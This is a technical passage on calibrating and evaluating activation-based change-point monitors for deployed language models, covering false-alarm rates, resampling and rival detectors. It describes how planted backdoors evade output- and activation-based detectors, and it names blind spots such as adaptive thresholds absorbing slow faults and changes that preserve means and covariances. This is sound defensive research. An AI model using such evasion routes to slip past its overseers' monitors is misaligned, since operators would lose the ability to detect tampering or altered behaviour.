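Successive requests in a conversation resemble one another. If each conversation has m requests, and two requests from the same conversation have a correlation of ρ in the quantity being averaged, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent requests. This factor is called the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example for test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the average is only as precise as one from 29% as many independent prompts.

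When conversations vary in size, m in the formula is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives long conversations more weight than the plain average does. Suppose 90 conversations have one request each and 10 have 31 each. The plain average is 4 requests, but m is (90 + 9,610)/400, or about 24. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is then 3.3 instead of 1.3. The error can be far larger when one prompt produces many samples. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of activations, treating every row as independent would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

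The effective sample size also depends on what the operator is estimating. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) examines cutoffs estimated from clustered data, and a monitor's threshold is set the same way from past scores. The relevant correlation is between whether one score exceeds the cutoff and whether another score from the same cluster does. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows gave the same precision as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile.

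The correlation between scores can mislead because it can be near zero even when high scores tend to occur together. Noonan scored almost 12,000 reading-comprehension questions and found a correlation of −0.003 between scores from the same paragraph, but 0.064 between indicators of whether those scores exceeded the 90th percentile. Resampling whole conversations avoids the need to estimate these correlations.

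### Repeated tests

Even a perfectly calibrated test raises false alarms if the operator runs it often enough. Hourly tests on 32 layers at a 1% false-alarm rate produce 24 × 32 × 0.01 ≈ 7.7 false alarms a day on average. Dependence between layers doesn't change this average, only how the alarms cluster. With independent layers, the first false alarm arrives after 3.6 hours on average. If all the layers always raised alarms together, the first would take 100 hours on average, but 32 would arrive at once.

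The average run length is the average time until the first false alarm when nothing ever changes. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes it from two other criteria: the probability of a false alarm by a given deadline, and the probability of ever raising one. Suppose an operator runs one independent test an hour and wants an average run length of 30 days, or 720 hours. Each test then needs a false-alarm rate of 1/720, with these results:

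| Criterion | Value |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per test | 0.14% |
| Average run length | 30 days |
| Chance of a false alarm in the first day | 3% |
| Chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days | 63% |
| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | 100% |

The average run length gives little information about when false alarms occur. A monitor with an average run length of 30 days could raise a false alarm immediately half the time and after 60 days the other half. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by each fixed time.

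Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much more demanding, because the false-alarm rates of all future tests must add up to a small total. For example, giving test number k a rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²k²) keeps the total at 5% over an endless run. For a normally distributed score, the threshold then reaches 5.3 after 30 days of hourly tests and 6.1 after a year, while a constant rate of 1/720 needs a threshold of only 3.0. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter control often lengthens the detection delay.

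For an operator whose staff investigate each alarm, it is more practical to set a target for the average run length and limit the chance of a false alarm in the first day or week. An auditor who intends to accuse a company of an undisclosed change has more reason to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If a monitor raises too many alarms, engineers may start to ignore it. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested detectors of shifts in a model's inputs over 30 simulated days of monitoring. The population stability index, a widely used measure, raised frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors less sensitive.

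### Calibrating on unchanged data

Instead of correcting the textbook threshold for each problem in turn, the operator can run the monitor on data without a change and see what scores it produces. They first have to decide what counts as one alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, treats this as a separate requirement from good detection scores. It also checks whether enough data supports the threshold and whether the threshold carries over to new conditions. Here, an alarm means that at least one layer exceeds its threshold in a given hour. The calibration could then work as follows:

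1. Split the unchanged data by date into three parts, and keep every conversation within one part.
2. Estimate the reference mean and Ω for each layer from the earliest part.
3. Run the complete monitor on the middle part, including any rule that requires several flags in a row.
4. For each hour, record the largest score over all layers, after putting the layers on a common scale.
5. Resample the first two parts many times, in whole conversations or blocks of time, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each resample.
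6. Choose the threshold that gives the desired average run length across the resampled records.
7. Count the false alarms on the last part, which has played no role so far.

Keeping the first two parts separate makes the threshold account for estimation error. For example, if Ω is the plain inverse of a covariance matrix from 5,300 independent Gaussian samples of 200 features, the prediction-error variances on new data average about 8% more than the reference implies. With w = 50, this raises the average score by about 1.6 and the false-alarm rate per window from 1% to roughly 25%. Scores computed on the samples used to estimate Ω would not show these increases. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) also finds, for a different test on dependent data, that the bound on the error probability rises when the original distribution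 has to be estimated.

Re-estimating Ω in every resample requires more distinct requests than features. A resample of 300 requests contains only about 190 distinct ones, so the covariance matrix of 200 features has no inverse. *Change-point detection in high-dimensional covariance structure* (2016) rejects ordinary resampling for this reason and defines a different bootstrap statistic. The problem doesn't arise with 149,000 requests.

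### Resampling in blocks

Resampling tokens or requests one at a time destroys the dependence between them and makes the threshold too low. Resampling blocks of consecutive tokens or requests preserves the dependence only if the blocks are long enough. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, blocks of 10 tokens give a variance factor of 5.6 instead of the correct 9.5, while blocks of 100 give 9.1. If the correlation levels off above zero within a text, each block must contain at least the whole text.

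For live traffic, the operator can resample either conversations or blocks of time. Resampling conversations works if separate conversations are independent given the hour and topic. Resampling blocks of time also preserves the effects of things that influence many users at once, such as a news story or a busy server. Whole days are a natural choice of block, but four weeks of data contain only 28 of them.

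A related method is faster because it doesn't rebuild the data. *Finite sample change point inference and identification for high-dimensional mean vectors* (2017) adds up the centred values in each block and multiplies each sum by its own random normal number. When each block has one sample, this reduces to the method for independent data. The paper tests for changes in means, but a covariance is the mean of a product of two centred features, so an operator could apply the method to those products.

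The operator should resample all the layers together. *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) resamples the coordinates of its data this way, which preserves the dependence between them. This can help substantially with 32 layers that all read from the same residual stream. With a target of one false alarm in 30 days, the Bonferroni correction allows each layer's hourly test a false-alarm rate of 1/23,040, or a threshold of 3.9 for a normal score. If the layers were almost copies of one another, 3.0 would be enough. Taking the largest score across layers each hour gives the right threshold between these two values, and the operator doesn't have to model the dependence.

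### Matching the time of day and the topic

The calibration data must also resemble the traffic the monitor will see. The mix of topics can differ between day and night, and the correlations between activations can change with it. Calibrating on day and night data together avoids an alarm every night, but it raises the threshold so much that the monitor could miss a real change during the day.

Setting one threshold for each group of similar hours, such as weekday nights, is more practical than setting one for each hour of the week, because four weeks of data contain only four examples of each hour. The operator can also reweight the stored reference requests so that their mix of topics matches the current window, then recompute the reference. This prevents a shift between known topics from raising an alarm, so the operator should track topic shares separately.

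Methods that control false alarms over an indefinitely long run still need matching. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes such a monitor for the calibration of a model's predicted probabilities, and warns that variation in the data stream over time may inflate the monitor's long-run false-alarm rate.

### What calibration cannot fix

If the model changed before the reference period began, the baseline already includes the altered co-variation, and no threshold will reveal the change. A change partway through the period inflates the scores and therefore the threshold, which makes later changes harder to detect. *Uniform change point tests in high dimension* (2015) warns that a naive block bootstrap "can go severely wrong" when the data contain change points, and filters out the affected blocks. The 2026 method for functional time series estimates the mean separately on each side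 of a suspected change and leaves out the data near it. An operator can similarly run an offline search for changes in the reference period before calibrating.

Letting the threshold adapt to recent data creates the same problem continuously. A common rule raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after every alarm and lowers it by ηα after every test without one, where α is the target rate and η sets the step size. After N tests, the threshold has moved by η × (number of alarms − αN). If it ends near where it started, the alarm rate must have been close to α, even if the model changed. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor can adjust to a slow fault while its alarm rate stays on target. An on-target alarm rate is therefore no evidence that the model is unchanged, although a steady rise in the threshold would be a warning. A fixed threshold, recalibrated only after checking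 for changes, is safer.

Setting a threshold for rare false alarms also requires a long period without changes. If the threshold is the highest score from n independent unchanged hours, the average false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1) per hour. An operator who records one maximum over all layers each hour therefore needs about 30 days of data to get one false alarm every 30 days on average. Setting a separate Bonferroni threshold for each layer this way would take more than two and a half years of data. With 30 days of hourly maximums, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is at least three times the target, because the threshold is a single hour's score. Resampling conversations within each hour can add new combinations of requests, but not unusual days that are missing from the record.

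A correct threshold may be too high for the changes that matter to trigger an alarm. In the example with a kurtosis of 9, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per window requires a threshold of about 39 instead of 2.33. All the prediction-error variances must then rise by about 30% to give a 95% chance of detection, compared with 14% for Gaussian data. Using a window of 200 samples instead of 50 would restore the original sensitivity but mean a longer wait. Clipping or transforming the features to reduce their kurtosis would also help.

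## Testing the monitor against simpler ones

No published study appears to have tested precision-matrix change-point detection on a language model's activations. The closest evidence comes from one study that tracked covariance eigenvalues during training and another that used fitted Gaussians to flag unusual inputs. A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but the monitor could still miss changes that matter or detect them no sooner than a simpler method would.

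### Covariance eigenvalues during training

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) deliberately changed the training of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Three runs with different random seeds each began with 300 ordinary steps. Wang then continued each run in four separate ways for 600 more steps: normally, with a learning rate 15 times as high, with the same eight examples repeated, and with mathematics problems at eight times the learning rate. Every 10 steps, the model processed the same 256 held-out texts (about 31,000 tokens).

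The monitor tracked five summaries of the last layer's activations, including the effective rank of the covariance matrix. For each summary it ran a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in both directions. If z_t is the standardised summary at measurement t, the upward sum is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5).

Each of the ten sums falls back after small fluctuations but keeps growing during a lasting shift. The monitor raised an alarm when any sum crossed its threshold. Wang set the thresholds using the normal continuations of two runs, tested them on the third, and repeated this so that each run was the test run once.

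The eigenvalue monitor detected every planted change within 10 to 60 steps, but it also raised a false alarm on the normal continuation of all three runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps. A much simpler monitor, which tracks the model's loss on the same texts, detected every planted change within 10 to 30 steps and never raised a false alarm. The eigenvalue monitor was faster in only one of nine comparisons, by a single measurement.

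The false alarms occurred mainly because two normal runs were too few for calibration. One summary was 814.2 in one run and 812.9 and 813.1 in the others, though its standard deviation within runs was only 0.5. Measuring each run relative to its own value at step 300 removed one of the three false alarms. A deployed model should be easier to monitor because its weights stay fixed between updates, whereas the model was still training even in Wang's normal runs.

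The eigenvalues helped distinguish kinds of damage. In a longer set of runs, repeating eight examples made the loss 75% higher than in normal training and raised the effective rank from about 175 to 329. The high learning rate lowered a related measure of rank. A monitor that flagged only falling rank would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. But these changes were severe, and eigenvalues can stay the same while the relationships between features change, so the study doesn't show how well a monitor of individual edges would work.

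### Gaussian detection of unusual inputs

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if a prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so a detector could not succeed by memorising names.

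One detector fitted a Gaussian to the normal activations in each layer and scored each test prompt by its Mahalanobis distance. Earlier sections used the square of this distance. The average AUC was 0.741 for Llama and 0.816 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance.

A second score, called quantum entropy, makes more use of the covariance matrix. It rescales the test activations so that normal data would have variance one in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more than that. The eigenvalues of the rescaled covariance matrix are the same ones that Bao and colleagues' online detector tracks. Each prompt's score combines its overall distance from normal with its distance along the direction of greatest variance. The results, combined across layers, were:

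| Task | Llama AUC | Mistral AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Squaring | 1.000 | Not reported |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Population of a city | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| Science questions | 0.386 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.791 | 0.936 |

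No detector worked on every task. In three of the Llama tasks (hemisphere, sentence implication and science), the model had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so a detector had little to find. Leaving those tasks out raises Llama's average to about 0.90. The population task is still a clear failure, because the model did behave differently on it. Quantum entropy needs a batch of unlabelled test prompts, so it can't flag the first unusual prompt when it arrives.

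The study offers little evidence that co-variation improved detection. On Llama, a distance computed from SAE latents without their covariances had an average AUC of 0.729, and counting the latents that had never been active on normal prompts gave 0.737. Both are close to the 0.741 of the full Mahalanobis distance, although that used raw activations instead of latents. The difference between the average Alice and Bob activations seems to have mattered more. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when the squared distance between these averages was below 1% of the total variance.

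### Flagging one input or detecting a lasting change

In that experiment, the detector had to separate two kinds of prompt, and nothing changed over time, including the weights. A change-point monitor has to detect whether the distribution of a whole stream of requests has changed, and a score that works well for one task may work badly for the other.

A weak score for single requests can be enough to detect a lasting change. If a normally distributed score separates affected from unaffected requests with an AUC of only 0.6, affected requests score about 0.36 standard deviations higher on average. That difference is far too small to tell whether a single request is affected, but if a change affects every request, the average over 200 independent requests moves by five standard errors. If the change affects only 1% of requests, moving the average by five standard errors takes about two million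 requests.

Conversely, a request on which two features each lie 10 standard deviations above their means is easy to flag on its own, but in a window of 10,000 requests it raises the covariance of those features by only 0.01, about one standard error. An operator worried about rare attacks therefore also needs a detector for single inputs, and good results from that detector are not evidence that a change-point monitor would work.

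### Rival monitors that use activations or weights

Earlier methods also monitor a network's internal values. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, by Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, applies control charts, a standard tool of factory quality control, to embeddings to detect changes in incoming data. *MAGDiff* (2023) detects shifts in a classifier's inputs by comparing activation graphs. Unlike the edges of a Gaussian graphical model, the edges of these graphs represent the signal passing along each connection for a given input rather than a correlation between features.

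Distance from stored examples is still a common signal of input drift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) averages the final layer's activations over the text that describes a situation, then measures the distance from that average to its nearest neighbours in a reference pool. It also runs a CUSUM and two other tests on the stream of decisions, with thresholds set by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise an alarm.

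To judge updates rather than inputs, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, compare histograms of activations. Their method, MIST, looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the input switches on. It works as follows:

1. Train and then fine-tune a model many times on clean data.
2. For each pair, summarise every layer before and after fine-tuning as a histogram of the values entering its nonlinear function, and measure the distance between the two histograms.
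3. Compute the mean and covariance of these distances across the clean pairs.
4. Flag a new update if its own distances are too far from that distribution.

Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, accuracy averaged 0.95 after one update and 0.89 after several. The models tested were classifiers, and repeating the training many times would take far more compute for a large language model. The histograms also don't show which neurons are active together. A covariance monitor could usefully compare an update with the normal effect of fine-tuning, since almost any update will change some covariances.

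Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find out what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested methods based on weights, mean activations and output probabilities. Each method produced ranked lists of words and was scored by the rank of a word that named the hidden behaviour. This score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors, because a real auditor doesn't know the word in advance.

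On the unmodified backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The attacker could defeat both the output method and the mean-activation method by penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger, but the best weight-based method still ranked a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other changes, such as reordering the hidden neurons, defeated the weight-based methods but not the other two, so no method resisted both kinds of evasion.

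A covariance monitor shares a weakness with the methods that failed, because it also relies on ordinary prompts. A backdoor trained to leave outputs unchanged on such prompts might still alter internal covariances, but nobody has tested this. Reordering the neurons would set off a monitor that tracked them by position, even though the model's outputs would stay the same. It would not change SAE latents from the residual stream.

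### Tests of outputs

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends monitoring observable behaviour, with the optional addition of internal representations, which are specific to each model and often unavailable. Output tests are also very sensitive at detecting new weights and require very few resources.

In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They repeated this ten times for each of two versions, averaged each token's log probability, and used a permutation test on the average difference between versions. To measure sensitivity, they made 58 variants of each of five models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The results, with the cost of testing every hour for a year, were:

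| Test | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect for all three tests.

When only tokens are available, Chauvin and colleagues use "border inputs", which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At very low temperature (with almost no randomness in choosing tokens), a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. They find these prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produce different first tokens. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses only tokens.

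A covariance monitor that runs on a fixed prompt set therefore has to improve on a test that uses a one-letter prompt. A checksum is enough to tell whether the weight file changed. The monitor's possible advantages are detecting shifts in live inputs and identifying the features involved.

Operators who care mainly about quality can monitor errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with a small number of human labels and a second language model. In one simulation, harder questions began to arrive at time 200 and the error rate passed its permitted level at time 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about time 500, and the comparison method did so at about 530. Although the monitor's alarm was late, it indicated a problem that users would notice.

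| Monitor | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The weight file in use | Shows nothing about inputs or serving software |
| Mean activations | Stored activations from a reference period | Weak after broad fine-tuning |
| Distance between embeddings | A pool of reference inputs | Cannot separate new inputs from new weights by itself |
| Activation histograms | A trusted earlier model and repeated clean fine-tunes | Evidence comes from classifiers |
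| Model diffing | Weights of both versions | Someone has to interpret the results |
| Loss on fixed text | Probabilities of the text's tokens | Misses input shifts |
| Output log probabilities | A fixed prompt and access to log probabilities | Shows that something changed, but not what |
| Error rate | Some human labels | Slow when labels are scarce |

### A test with planted changes

The test proposed here would compare the covariance monitor with these rivals. Nobody appears to have run it. The experimenter takes one log of stored prompts and an open-weight model with a frozen SAE, and records the same 200 latents per request as in the example configuration. There are five conditions:

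| Condition | What changes | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Only the GPU type and batch size, as in routine operation | No alarm |
| Topic shift | Programming requests rise from 20% to 40% of the total | Inputs |
| Lower precision | The server stores the same weights in 4 bits | Serving |
| Benign fine-tune | The model trains further on general conversations | Weights |
| Narrow harmful fine-tune | The model trains on risky financial advice | Weights |

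The features depend only on the prompts and not on the model's answers, so the experimenter has to run the log through each version only once. To plant a change at noon on day 10, they use the original model's features until noon and the altered model's features afterwards. They can reuse the same features to plant changes at hundreds of other times. To create the topic shift, they only have to select different prompts.

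Varying the time of the change is important. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested detectors on the training logs of a small image classifier. They recorded the norm of the weights, not activations, and changed the training at a known step by freezing layers, deleting weights or lowering the learning rate. Their main detector looked for a fall in the estimated dimension of the norm's path over time. With the change always at step 4,000, it found 27 of 28 strong changes and raised no false alarms on 16 comparison logs. Results were much worse when they varied the step:

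| Quantity monitored | Changes detected | Unchanged runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 19 of 30 | 5 of 10 |
| Average step-to-step change, relative to overall variation | 29 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Average step-to-step change | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The simplest quantity did best, which is a good reason to include very simple rivals in the planted-change test.

Inserting the same fine-tuned model at hundreds of different times still tests the monitor on only one model. Wang's monitor detected each kind of damage in all three runs, but with so few runs the true detection rate could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). Ten detections in ten separately trained models would raise that lower limit to 74%, so the experimenter should repeat each fine-tune with about ten random seeds.

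The harmful fine-tune also needs a control. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with normal answers. Without such controls, two of their results would have looked like backdoor detections when they were only signs of fine-tuning. Here, the control would be a model fine-tuned on the same financial questions with sound advice as the answers. If the monitor reacts equally to both models, it has detected training on financial questions rather than training on harmful advice.

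### False alarms, delays and causes

The experimenter should split the unchanged log into three parts, as in the earlier calibration procedure, and give every monitor the same target, such as one false alarm in 30 days. Checking that target takes a long record, because a monitor that raises no alarm in k weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/k per week (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below about one a month therefore takes 13 weeks without an alarm. For a simulated service with 5,000 requests a day, the log would have to contain about 755,000 requests: 150,000 each for the reference and the thresholds, and 455,000 for the final count.

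Average detection delay is misleading if it leaves out the changes a monitor missed. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how quickly detectors can detect when a model starts writing unsupported statements. The detectors used 33 numbers per token, such as text statistics and output probabilities, but no activations. A CUSUM that assumed uncorrelated Gaussian features took 41 tokens on average, while a trained recurrent network took 11 to 13. But at the same false-alarm rate, every detector found fewer than a third of the cases, and the delay was 56 to 66 tokens by a measure that also accounts for misses. The planted-change test should therefore report the share of changes found within a fixed time, such as one day, and count each miss as a delay of that full length.

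Itkin also uses a classical lower limit on the average delay. If γ is the average number of samples between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per sample after the change, then no detector can do better than about

ln γ / D

samples when γ is large. One false alarm in 30 days at 5,000 requests a day gives γ = 150,000. When one correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, D is about 0.031, so the limit is about 390 requests, or just under two hours. A detector that knew both distributions could approach this limit. One that has to search 19,900 pairs will take longer, and the comparison shows how much of the delay comes from the method and not from the size of the change.

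The last measure is whether the operator identifies the right cause after an alarm. The operator can use the two-by-two comparison of old and new models on old and new inputs, and a checksum to distinguish new weights from a change in serving. Results should be reported separately for each condition, because an operator who always answered "the model or its server" would be right in three of the four changed conditions.

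Distinguishing the harmful fine-tune from a benign one is a harder task and should be scored separately. Following the idea behind MIST, the experimenter could make 20 benign fine-tunes and measure how much each one changes the covariance matrix. If harm made no difference, the harmful fine-tune would have a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of causing the largest change of the 21. A larger change could also come from more data or a higher learning rate, so these settings should be the same for all 21 fine-tunes.

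### Removing the mean shift

A change in the means alone may be enough to detect many updates. To find out what co-variation adds, the experimenter can remove the mean shift and run the test again. Let m_old and m_new be the average feature vectors of the two versions over the whole log. Each sample after the change becomes

x_new − (m_new − m_old),

which gives the new data their old means but leaves their covariance matrix as it was. The experimenter can also rescale each feature to its old variance, so that only the correlations differ. Adding the mean shift to the old model's features instead produces a change in the means alone:

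| Data after the planted change | Means | Variances | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's features | New | New | New |
| Mean shift removed | Old | New | New |
| Mean shift removed, variances rescaled | Old | Old | New |
| Old model's features plus the mean shift | New | Old | Old |

If the monitor still detects a fine-tune in the third row, the correlations carry a signal of their own. If it raises alarms in the fourth row, it is responding to a shift in means rather than a change in co-variation. The experimenter should make these adjustments after any transformation of the features. Otherwise, the adjustments would move a latent's many zeros to some other value, and a method designed for data with zeros would detect that as a change.

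A change that preserved the means and covariances of all the monitored features would pass unseen.

The main comparison should be between two sets of monitors that are allowed the same total number of false alarms. One set would track means, variances and output log probabilities, and the other would add the covariance monitor. Each monitor in the larger set then gets a smaller share of the allowed false alarms and needs a higher threshold, so the larger set could detect fewer changes than the smaller one, even if the covariance monitor works well on its own.
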